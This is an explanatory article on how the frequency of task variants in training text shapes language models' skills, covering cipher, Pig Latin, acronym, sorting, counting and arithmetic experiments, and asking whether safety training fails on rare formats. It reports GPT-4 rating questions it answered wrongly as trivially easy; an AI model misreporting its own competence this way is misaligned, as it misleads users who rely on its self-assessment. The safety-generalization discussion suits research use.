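# How training-data frequency shapes language models' procedural skills, and what it predicts about safety training

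## How language models are trained, and what counts as a variant of a procedure

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to translate, write software, solve equations and decode messages. The longest part of a model's training consists of predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. As a result, a model may carry out one version of a procedure well and another badly, even when the two are equally hard in principle, and the version it does well tends to be the one that appears more often in its training text. In a well-known example from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could often decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, but almost never one that moves every letter 2 places.

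The pattern matters for safety because developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a separate and much smaller round of training, on very different text. If a model's skills depend on the text it was trained on, its safety behavior may too.

### From tokens to a chatbot

Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are pieces roughly the size of a word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a string of nonsense is split into several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over every token tᵢ in the training text. The sum does not distinguish passages that teach ciphers or arithmetic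 from any other text, and a cipher that appears on ten thousand pages contributes far more terms than one that appears on a hundred.

Pretraining is the first and longest phase, in which the model does this over a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full recipe and data for its Olmo models, which makes them a useful example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 to 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. When given a question, it may reply with more questions, because questions often appear in lists.

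Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but from example conversations in which an assistant answers a request well. Preference tuning shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring program rewards the good ones. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human judgements or a simple check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Reasoning models get a lot of reinforcement learning, which trains them to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

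Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow stated rules. Developers usually use the same methods as in the rest of post-training and mix safety examples into the other material. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes doing this during instruction tuning as the prevailing practice in the research literature.

Instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives about 0.6 billion tokens for instruction tuning and 4 trillion for pretraining, a ratio of roughly 1 to 6,700, in an account built around the earlier OLMo 2 models. Only a small share of instruction tuning concerns safety. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues list 2,268,468 instruction-tuning prompts, of which 89,642, or about 4 percent, concern safety. The share is about 5 percent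 for the ordinary chat version. It is somewhat higher in preference tuning, at 6 percent for the reasoning model and 10 percent for the chat model, while the reinforcement learning prompts have no safety category. If safety also made up 5 percent of OLMo 2's instruction-tuning tokens (an assumption, since these shares count prompts), the model would have been trained on around 30 million safety tokens, less than one for every hundred thousand tokens of pretraining.

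The safety data is also narrow, since all of those Olmo 3 prompts come from the same three datasets. The mixture contains nearly 100,000 multilingual prompts, but the Olmo team added them for chat and basic competence in other languages. Commercial laboratories don't publish tables like these and very probably put more work into safety than an open research project does, so the exact ratios may not apply to their models. But bringing safety examples anywhere near the volume or variety of the pretraining text would take an extraordinary effort.

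Even a small number of safety examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model on between 600 and 1,800 safety examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.75 percent of the test requests after training on 600 examples, 1 percent after 1,000, and 0.7 percent after 1,800. These results don't show how the model would respond to a request in a form that none of the training examples took.

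Šekrst found a clear case of post-training weakening outside the format it was taught in, which is a reason to worry about changes of format. She traced where models get the habit of saying that they are not conscious, and found that the stock denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the instruction-tuning conversations. When she removed the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, most of this trained self-description disappeared and the models went back towards their base-model behaviour. Her models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she tested a habit of self-description rather than a safety rule.

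Some researchers go further and defend the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that post-training mostly selects a style of reply. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by estimating the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights. The paper covers mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs using a model that had only been pretrained could reach strong scores, but they sometimes had to be gigabytes long. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough. Critics of the hypothesis point to tasks on which models keep improving through a great deal of fine-tuning. Post-training also now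 includes so much mathematics and code that it is hard to see it as only a change of style. McCoy and colleagues make the more modest claim that pretraining is the sensible place to start because it lasts so much longer.

What each phase teaches may also change. *Safety Pretraining* tests building safety into the first phase, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic examples to the existing pretraining mix improves alignment with a marginal loss of general ability. Adding such examples on a large scale would narrow the gap in volume described above.

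### One procedure, many variants

A procedure is a fixed set of steps that turns an input into an answer. A task variant, or variant, is a version of the procedure with the same steps but a different setting. Sorting words from Z to A is a variant of sorting them from A to Z. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is a variant of converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which involves multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

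The example that researchers return to most often is the shift cipher, which moves every letter k places along the alphabet and wraps round from z to a. People call it rot-k, short for "rotate by k". Number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25. To encode a letter x, compute (x + k) mod 26, which means add k and subtract 26 if the total passes 25. To decode a letter y, compute (y − k) mod 26. Here is "Stay here" under a shift of 13 and a shift of 2:

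| | S | t | a | y | h | e | r | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 18 | 19 | 0 | 24 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| After a shift of 13 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 11 | 20 | 17 | 4 | 17 |
| Encoded letter | F | g | n | l | u | r | e | r |
| After a shift of 2 | 20 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 19 | 6 |
| Encoded letter | U | v | c | a | j | g | t | g |

Rot-13 turns "Stay here" into "Fgnl urer", and rot-2 turns it into "Uvca jgtg". If letters are numbered from A = 0, decoding the F in the first message means subtracting 13 from 5 to get −8, then adding 26 to get 18, which is S. Decoding the U in the second means subtracting 2 from 20, which also gives 18. A programmer would write one function for both, with the shift k as an input. Because 13 is half of 26, applying rot-13 twice restores the original, so the same operation encodes and decodes. Decoding any other shift requires knowing which direction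 to move the letters, which an instruction to move each letter two places back specifies.

This is why we expect a person who can decode one shift to manage the rest. We assume that someone who turns "Fgnl urer" back into "Stay here" has grasped the rule, which is the same for every value of k. If anything, rot-2 should be easier, as McCoy and colleagues note, because there is less counting to do. The assumption can fail even for people. Someone with a printed rot-13 table could read off answers without knowing how to build the table for another shift. We don't yet know whether a language model has something more like the rule or more like the table, and a correct answer on rot-13 alone can't settle it.

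Language models read tokens instead of letters, which could make the comparison unfair. To check this, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, and both models scored above 99 percent. So the models can spell, at least ordinary words. The result is weaker evidence about the odd fragments that software cuts a string like "Uvca" into. But both shifts turn English into gibberish, so this problem doesn't obviously favour one over the other.

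A shift cipher is an encoding, meaning a systematic way to rewrite text in another form. Base64 is another encoding, which email programs use to represent files as plain characters.

### Estimating how often a variant appears

The task frequency of a variant is how often examples of it appear in the training text. For most well-known models, nobody outside the company can count this directly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded thirteen developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year before, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

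Researchers therefore count occurrences in a corpus proxy, a public body of text that stands in for the secret training data. Three proxies come up repeatedly. C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, has about 154 billion tokens, and the Pile, which combines 22 mostly English sources, has about 286 billion (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, *What's In My Big Data?*, 2023). *Dolma* (2024) has three trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code, books and social media. Searching such collections used to be slow, but the index introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024) can count any string in 1.4 trillion tokens in about 20 milliseconds.

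Deciding which string to count is harder. McCoy and colleagues searched C4 for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "rot13" and "the next letter in the alphabet", then read the hits by hand. They excluded hits for a gene called ROT2 and a scheme for disguising digits called rot-5, and counted each remaining document once. They had first tried to find the encoded text itself by searching for common words in shifted form, but this produced false matches. For example, "stop" moved back one letter is "rsno", which in C4 is an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. They state that their final method assumes that C4 resembles the training data of the GPT models, that the search phrases catch a representative sample, and that pages mentioning a shift are a fair guide to pages demonstrating it.

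Some evidence supports the first assumption. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions in five collections, including C4 and the Pile. The rankings agreed closely across collections, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Those counts are for facts, though, and counts for procedures might not agree as closely. In the best direct check, which is small, McCoy and colleagues counted examples of four versions of Pig Latin, the children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds a syllable. The versions differ in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. C4 had 32, 22, 12 and 9 examples of the four versions, and the Pile had 68, 46, 26 and 8, so the order was the same in both.

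Public collections each favour certain sources. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. Rot-13 appears mostly on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mainly in texts that explain ciphers, so a corpus with more forum posts would have a different ratio of rot-13 to the other two. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile are copies. If a developer removes copies before training, as the Olmo 3 team did, a raw count no longer reflects the text the model is trained on.

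Searching for a fixed phrase also misses the same content worded differently. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) uses infini-gram to estimate how often Dolma contains two-number additions in the form "x + y =", and treats the result as a lower bound because additions can be written in other ways.

For programming languages, a cruder proxy for training-data frequency is the number of public code repositories. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted topic labels on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck (a deliberately awkward language with eight commands) and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. Labels undercount repositories, but Sharma and Chopra argue that they do so evenly across languages, which would leave the ratios sound. I would not rely on the exact figures, because repositories vary hugely in size, but Python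 is clearly thousands of times more common than Shakespeare.

All of these proxies cover pretraining but leave out post-training. A variant that is rare on the web may be common in the exercises that a laboratory writes for its reasoning models. Olmo 3's instruction tuning alone includes more than 460,000 prompts on Python algorithms. Sharma and Chopra chose obscure languages partly because no company has a commercial reason to train on them. Outsiders can't be as sure that companies haven't trained their models on variants of ciphers and arithmetic.

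When one variant is a hundred times as common as another and the steps are equally hard, rough counts are still enough to test whether a model is better at the more common one. If frequency predicts which disguised forms of text a model can read, does it also predict where the model's safety training fails to generalize?

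## Common and rare variants of the same procedure

McCoy and colleagues tested whether models are better at common variants by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of tasks that require the same steps but appear in ordinary text at very different rates. The pairs came from ciphers, word games, arithmetic and sorting. Both models date from June 2023 and newer ones do far better, so the scores are out of date. The experiments are still worth knowing in detail because McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from how models learn and took care to keep everything but frequency the same.

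### What next-word prediction rewards

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, after *telos*, the Greek word for a goal. It predicts a system's strengths and weaknesses from the problem the system developed to solve. Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds every year and has to find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on buried food. The same reasoning predicts problems when a system does something it didn't develop to do. For example, some biologists attribute human back pain to walking on two legs with a mammalian body that evolved for walking on four.

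McCoy and colleagues use a scheme from the psychologist John Anderson to describe the problem a language model is trained to solve in three parts. The training task is to predict the next word, the training distribution is internet text, and the architecture is a neural network. When someone asks a chatbot to decode a message, they are asking for a skill that mattered in training only as far as it helped the model predict text.

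In the simplest version of the argument, training lowers the sum of a model's prediction errors, so skills that help on more pages lower it more. Suppose a web page shows a message in rot-13 and then the same message in plain English. A model that can decode rot-13 will have a low error on the plain version. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in C4 as rot-2, so if the pages are otherwise alike, getting better at rot-13 reduces the total error about 60 times as much as getting equally better at rot-2. A general rule for all 25 shifts would cover both, but a model that already handled the few common shifts would reduce its error very little by learning it.

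McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, put the argument in terms of probability. Given a coded message as input, the best answer is the output with the highest P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, that is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text. In a shift cipher, the first factor alone should determine the answer, because it is zero for every candidate but one. But a trained model can only estimate the fit, and its estimate is noisy when it is based on few examples.

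Some invented numbers show why the noise matters. Suppose a wrong sentence is 100 times as likely in ordinary English as the right one. If the model's estimate of fit favours the right sentence by 1,000 to 1, the right sentence comes out 10 times as likely overall. If the estimate favours it by only 10 to 1, the wrong sentence comes out 10 times as likely. A model with little experience of a cipher should therefore tend to give fluent wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave much as if they did this multiplication, not that they actually do it.

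They expected the frequency of a task to affect performance more reliably than the familiarity of a particular input, because neural networks usually handle new examples of a task they have learned, while generalizing to a new task is harder. They also note that any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. The effect therefore supports the hypothesis about frequency but does not show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible.

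The hypothesis is that rare variants are harder for a language model than common ones, not that a model can't do them, so a high score on a rare variant doesn't refute it. The results could still have contradicted it, if rare variants had turned out easier than common ones or if two equally common variants had produced very different scores. Because the comparison only requires treating both variants the same way, McCoy and colleagues mostly used prompts that simply asked for the answer, even though they knew other prompts would produce better scores.

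### Twenty-five shift ciphers

McCoy and colleagues tested every shift from 1 to 25. Each prompt named the shift, explained how it works and gave "Stay here!" in both coded and plain form, so the models did not have to identify the cipher. They then had to decode one sentence. The sentences came from articles no more than two weeks old on Global Voices, an online news service.

The same 100 sentences served as the answers for all 25 shifts. Models find some sentences easier to produce than others, whatever the task, and using the same ones throughout means that an easier set of answers can't explain why one shift scored higher than another. Accuracy here is the share of sentences that the model decoded without any mistake:

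| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-1 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Rot-2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Rot-3 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Rot-13 | 0.21 | about 0.5 |
| Each of the other 21 | 0.00 | below 0.03 |

The three shifts that GPT-4 could decode, rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13, are the three most common in C4, and it failed on the other 22. Writers who explain ciphers tend to start with rot-1, the smallest shift, or rot-3, which Julius Caesar used. The size of the shift can't explain the pattern, because GPT-4 failed on rot-2 but decoded rot-1 and rot-3, and both models did better on rot-13 than on many smaller shifts. Frequency doesn't explain how GPT-4's three successes rank, since rot-13 is by far the most common of them and had the lowest score.

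One wrong letter in a sentence of nearly 100 characters counted as a failure, so a model that got each character right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 37 percent. This scoring can turn a slight difference in skill into a large difference in accuracy. But GPT-4's published errors on rare shifts look like substituted sentences rather than slips. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, but when the same sentence was in rot-12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." For a rot-10 sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper, McCoy and colleagues report that it produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be". These answers fit the Bayesian argument well, since it predicts that a model that can barely decode a message will favor sentences that are already probable, such as famous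 or ordinary ones.

Shortening the messages did not raise accuracy much on the rare shifts either. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on single seven-letter words and found zero accuracy on most shifts when the model answered directly.

The difference also appeared when the models had to encode sentences rather than decode them. GPT-4 was significantly better at encoding in rot-13 than in rot-2. GPT-3.5 succeeded 2 percent of the time in rot-13 and never in rot-2, which is too rarely to compare the two.

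GPT-4's own difficulty ratings would not have warned users that these tasks were hard for it. After each of fifteen wrong answers to questions on counting, word swapping and rot-10, McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10. The rating was 1 every time. One reply included the explanation that counting characters is straightforward for a computer program.

### Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan

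Because GPT-4 either did well on a shift or failed almost completely, the ciphers give little sense of what happens at intermediate frequencies. Pig Latin is more useful here, because its common versions differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues tested the four versions they had counted in C4 and the Pile, along with a fifth that appears in neither:

| Added syllable | "art" becomes | Count in C4 | Count in the Pile |
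|---|---|---|---|
| -way | artway | 32 | 68 |
| -ay | artay | 22 | 46 |
| -yay | artyay | 12 | 26 |
| -hay | arthay | 9 | 8 |
| -say | artsay | 0 | 0 |

Each prompt described the version of Pig Latin and gave an example sentence. GPT-4's accuracy at translating English into Pig Latin tended to rise with the version's frequency. It ranged from 23 to 42 percent across the four versions that occur in the collections, and was highest for the most common one. The trend was statistically strong in both models, which is surprising because the versions treat most words identically and differ by about a letter in the rest.

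For a starker contrast, McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, which works like Pig Latin but adds -uv instead of -ay, so "main" becomes "ainmuv" rather than "ainmay". GPT-4 correctly converted 39 percent of sentences into Pig Latin and 13 percent into Boar Etruscan.

The English sentences were equivalent in the two conditions, but the answers inevitably differed in how probable they were as text. "Ainmuv" is an odder string than "ainmay" because nobody writes Boar Etruscan. GPT-4 might have failed because the answers were improbable, which is a separate effect from the rarity of the task. McCoy and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors changes the odds of a correct answer. They included the length of the question and answer in characters and in tokens, and the probability that GPT-2, an older OpenAI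 model, assigned to each. The choice of language still made a significant difference for both models. However, a regression can adjust only for the factors included in it, and GPT-2's probabilities are a rough guide to the probabilities GPT-4 would assign.

Decoding offers a cleaner comparison because the correct answers are ordinary English whichever language the question uses. GPT-4 was still significantly better at decoding Pig Latin than Boar Etruscan. GPT-3.5 also scored higher on Pig Latin, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Among the versions of Pig Latin, frequency had no significant effect on decoding in either model. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. That is plausible, since a reader who sees "arthay" hardly needs to know the rule to decode it. But the null result means that the finest-grained evidence for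 the frequency effect comes only from encoding, where the correct answers are hardest to match across versions.

### Acronyms and a temperature formula

Acronyms allow a much closer match between the common and rare variants. People often join the first letters of words but very rarely the second letters. McCoy and colleagues made 1,000 lists for each variant, all of seven seven-letter words. The first letters of "revolve edifice scrappy panicky outlast negated drizzle" spell RESPOND, and so do the second letters of "prequel leaping ascetic splurge policed invader edifice".

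When GPT-4 formed acronyms from lists of words, it got 76 percent right using the words' first letters and 3 percent right using their second letters. Rarer answers, longer words and awkward token boundaries cannot explain the gap, because both kinds of list had the same set of answers and drew on the same vocabulary. Every word was also two tokens long, with corresponding words split at the same place.

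It is less certain that the two tasks are equally hard in every other respect. The models' scores on the earlier spelling test showed that they could spell, so they had access to the second letters. But dictionaries, indexes and alphabetical lists all give special importance to the first letter of a word, which may make it easier for a model to retrieve. That effect would still come from the training text, but from its treatment of first letters in general and not from how often people form acronyms.

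In the arithmetic pair, the common task was to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Articles written for international readers contain many worked examples of this conversion. The rare task was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no particular meaning. The prompts gave only the arithmetic and didn't mention temperature. For an input of 328, GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 622.4 on the common task, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 on the rare one. Over 100 whole numbers between 0 and 999, it scored 33 percent on the common task and zero on the rare one.

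The two formulas give different outputs for the same inputs, and perhaps the temperature formula produced more familiar numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the formulas with the same answers, working backwards to find an input for each formula and letting the models round to the nearest whole number. GPT-4 scored 44 percent on the temperature formula and zero on the other, while GPT-3.5 scored 60 percent and 1 percent. Since the gap appeared whether the inputs or the outputs were matched, neither unfamiliar inputs nor unfamiliar outputs can explain it alone.

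Both models also applied the temperature formula more accurately when the prompt began by stating that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, the formula's normal use, even though the instructions already contained all the arithmetic. An opening sentence with no useful information also helped, but less. McCoy and colleagues got this result even when they used only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excludes 99.8 percent of the temperature pairs they found in a sample of C4.

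### Sorting, with a control

In nearly all of these pairs the rare variant might be harder in some way that the experimenters overlooked. The sorting experiment includes a check on this. The models had to sort lists of 10 to 20 common words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, and lists of whole numbers up to 10,000 into ascending or descending order. To estimate frequency, McCoy and colleagues counted phrases such as "in alphabetical order" in C4. There were 100 lists for each ordering:

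| Ordering | Count in C4 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The paper's appendix gives the first count as 95,492, but alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse with either figure. Reversing the order lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 48 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 61.

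The models did not have similar trouble putting numbers in descending order, as they should have if sorting backwards were hard in itself. Descending order appears about 1.5 times as often as ascending order in C4, a much smaller gap than in the other pairs. GPT-4's scores on the two orders differed by only 2 points. GPT-3.5 was 8 points worse on descending order, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance with 100 lists for each order. The number lists therefore work as a control, because they keep the change of direction but remove most of the difference in frequency. Most of the difference in accuracy disappears too.

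The control has weaknesses. A phrase count misses every list that someone sorted without naming the order, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that ascending order often goes unnamed. People also learn to count down as well as up, but few learn to recite the alphabet backwards, so reverse alphabetical order might be harder for reasons that the phrase count doesn't capture. Backwards alphabets are scarce in the training text, however, so this would mainly change which frequency explains a language model's difficulty.

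### Other models and other prompts

The 2024 version of the study added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. It also replaced rot-2 with rot-12 as the main example of a rare cipher. Rot-12 requires almost exactly as much counting as rot-13. All five models were significantly better at first-letter acronyms than second-letter ones, and at alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues found less consistent results on other tasks. Llama 3 was slightly but not significantly better on the temperature formula than on the meaningless one. Gemini 1.0 did badly on both formulas and decoded none of the ciphers.

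Gemini's results on ciphers don't count for or against the hypothesis. If a model fails at both variants or gets everything right, its scores can't show a difference between them. The preliminary tests included two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, but both scored zero on most tasks, so the team could learn nothing from them about the effect of frequency.

Claude 3 is the most interesting exception because it decoded some rare shifts well. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that it had a more general decoding method than the other models. Its accuracy still peaked at rot-13, so any such method did not work equally well for every shift.

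Better prompts also reduced the gap without closing it. When McCoy and colleagues showed GPT-4 a worked example and told it to decode one letter at a time, its accuracy rose substantially. The difference between rot-13 and rot-2 was no longer significant, but the difference between rot-13 and rot-12 remained highly significant. Showing models several solved examples did not remove the effect of frequency either. In informal trials, letting GPT-4 write and run computer code did seem to help greatly.

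Reasoning training later narrowed the gap much further. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported that o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored similarly on the common and rare variants, though differences returned on harder versions of the sorting and cipher tasks.

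## The probability of the answer, the words and the number base

A question can be unusual for a language model even when the task is common. The answer may be a number that people write very often, such as 100, or less often, such as 83, and the numbers in the question can also be common or rare. The question may also drop an assumption that almost every other sum shares, for example by asking for the total in base 9 instead of base 10. These properties and task frequency can vary separately and don't matter equally, although people often treat them as the same thing.

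Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of ordinary text, whatever the task. Input probability is the same measure for the words or numbers in the question. A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one usual assumption changed, such as addition in base 9. McCoy and colleagues treat a counterfactual task as one more kind of rare variant, which is fair, but the familiar version of the task also gives the model a well-practiced wrong answer.

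### How a likely answer can beat the right one

In the Bayesian argument about shift ciphers, a fluent wrong answer can beat the right one when a model has learned the cipher imperfectly. Let x be the coded message, y the correct decoding and y′ a wrong one. The wrong decoding comes out ahead when

P(y′) / P(y) > P(x | y) / P(x | y′).

The left side measures how much likelier the wrong sentence is as ordinary text, and the right side measures how much better the correct sentence fits the message. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the right side would be infinite. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the right side is finite, and the worse the model has learned the cipher, the smaller it is.

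In rot-13, the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" becomes "bjy", whereas "own" would become "bja". Suppose, using invented figures, that a model rates "owl" as 200 times as likely as "own" from the encoded letters alone, but rates "own" as 5,000 times as likely to end the sentence. Combining the two makes "own" 25 times as likely as "owl", even though the model had good evidence for the right letter.

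McCoy and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took ordinary news sentences, changed one word in each to a similar but implausible one, and encoded the result in rot-13. Both models gave the plausible word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", "otters" into "others", and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy alone, because the argument predicts which mistakes the model will make as well as how often.

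The overall probability of a word can't explain every error. When GPT-4 decoded a rot-2 sentence about a decision influenced by the political climate, it wrote about a "decryption" engineered by a "programming language". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but the prompt had discussed ciphers, which made words about ciphers more likely. GPT-4 seems to have drifted towards text that was likely after that prompt.

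### Ordinary sentences and scrambled ones

To measure the effect on whole sentences, McCoy and colleagues made three sets of answers. The high-probability set was the Global Voices sentences from the cipher experiment. For the medium set, they used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which kept the grammar intact. For the low-probability set, they shuffled all but the first and last words of each medium sentence. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

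The task stayed the same throughout, and so did the instructions. GPT-4's accuracy fell every time the answers became less probable:

| Task | High-probability answers | Low-probability answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms from first letters | 76% | 67% |

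In the acronym task, each answer was a single word, and McCoy and colleagues compared common words such as STOPPED with rare ones such as GAMELIN. The effect was small for GPT-4 but larger for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell from 39 percent on common words to 18 percent on rare ones. That fits the inequality above, since GPT-4 was better at the task and so relied less on how likely the answer was.

The article-swapping result is harder to interpret because the question and answer contain nearly the same words, so an improbable answer always comes with an improbable question. McCoy and colleagues ran extra experiments and concluded that the answer's low probability was most likely the main cause. For rot-13, they checked that the coded messages were about equally improbable in all three conditions, so the drop from 51 to 13 percent doesn't have this problem.

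Rot-13 also allows a clean comparison, because encoding and decoding are the same operation and only the input differs. GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences from gibberish with 51 percent accuracy and encoded them with 21 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 21 percent and 2 percent. Reversing the order of words is also the same operation in both directions, and GPT-4 scored 97 percent when the answer was a normal sentence and 86 percent when the question was. Both models did better when the answer was ordinary text, which suggests that an improbable answer causes more trouble than an improbable question. The web may contain more examples of people decoding rot-13 than encoding it, which could explain part of that gap, but this would not obviously apply to reversing words.

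### Counting to 29

The same argument applies to counting errors. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29. If a model estimates a string's length only roughly, 29 and 30 will fit about equally well, and the model will tend to answer 30 because people write that number much more often.

To test this properly, the team gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of every length from 1 to 100, with 30 lists for each length. Some lists repeated one character and others contained different words. They estimated how common each number is from the first billion words of C4. Longer lists are naturally harder to count, and large numbers also tend to be rarer, so the two explanations overlap. Accuracy nevertheless followed the frequency of the number more closely than its size in all four cases. The figures below are rank correlations,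 ignoring the sign, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly:

| Model and items counted | Correlation with frequency | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, characters | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, words | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, characters | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, words | 0.74 | 0.57 |

In regressions that included both frequency and the size of the number, frequency had a highly significant effect every time. Size had a significant effect on counting characters but not on counting words (p = 0.56 for GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for GPT-4).

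They also ran a version that removes the overlap. They chose numbers at least twice as frequent as each of the two numbers below and the two above. For each chosen number, they compared 100 lists of that length with 25 lists of each of the four neighboring lengths, so the average length was the same in both groups. Both models were much more accurate when the correct count was the common number.

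GPT-4 could produce this result without being better at counting 30 things than at counting 29. A model that guesses 30 whenever a list seems to have about 30 items will get every list of 30 right and every list of 29 wrong, even though its counting skill is the same for both. Similarly, some of the 51 percent that GPT-4 scored on decoding ordinary sentences must reflect good guesses about what a news article would say. Testing a cipher only on ordinary sentences will therefore overestimate how well the model has learned the cipher.

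### Common and rare numbers in the question

The training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is secret, so McCoy and colleagues had to use C4 as a stand-in. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) could count terms in the actual training text because they tested three models trained on the Pile, which is public. The models came from EleutherAI, a group that releases open models. The largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters, and all three are very weak by current standards.

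They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often pairs of numbers appeared within five words of each other. They asked the models for sums and products such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. To measure the effect of frequency, they averaged the accuracy for each first number, then subtracted the score on the rarest tenth of these numbers from the score on the most common tenth.

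In a harder version, they replaced the plus or times sign with "#", so that the model had to work out the operation from solved examples. GPT-J's results when the prompt contained 16 solved examples were:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by frequency of the first number | Gap by frequency of the first number near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 points | 82.6 points |
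| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 points | 31.0 points |
| Multiplication, sign hidden | 11.0% | 39.6 points | 42.6 points |
| Addition, sign hidden | 26.2% | 38.5 points | 49.9 points |

The gap for multiplication was above 70 points whether the prompt contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the gap wasn't due to GPT-J having hardly ever seen them. The last column, which has the largest gaps, mixes input and output probability because it counts the answer as well as the question. This comes close to counting how often the Pile contains the multiplication fact itself.

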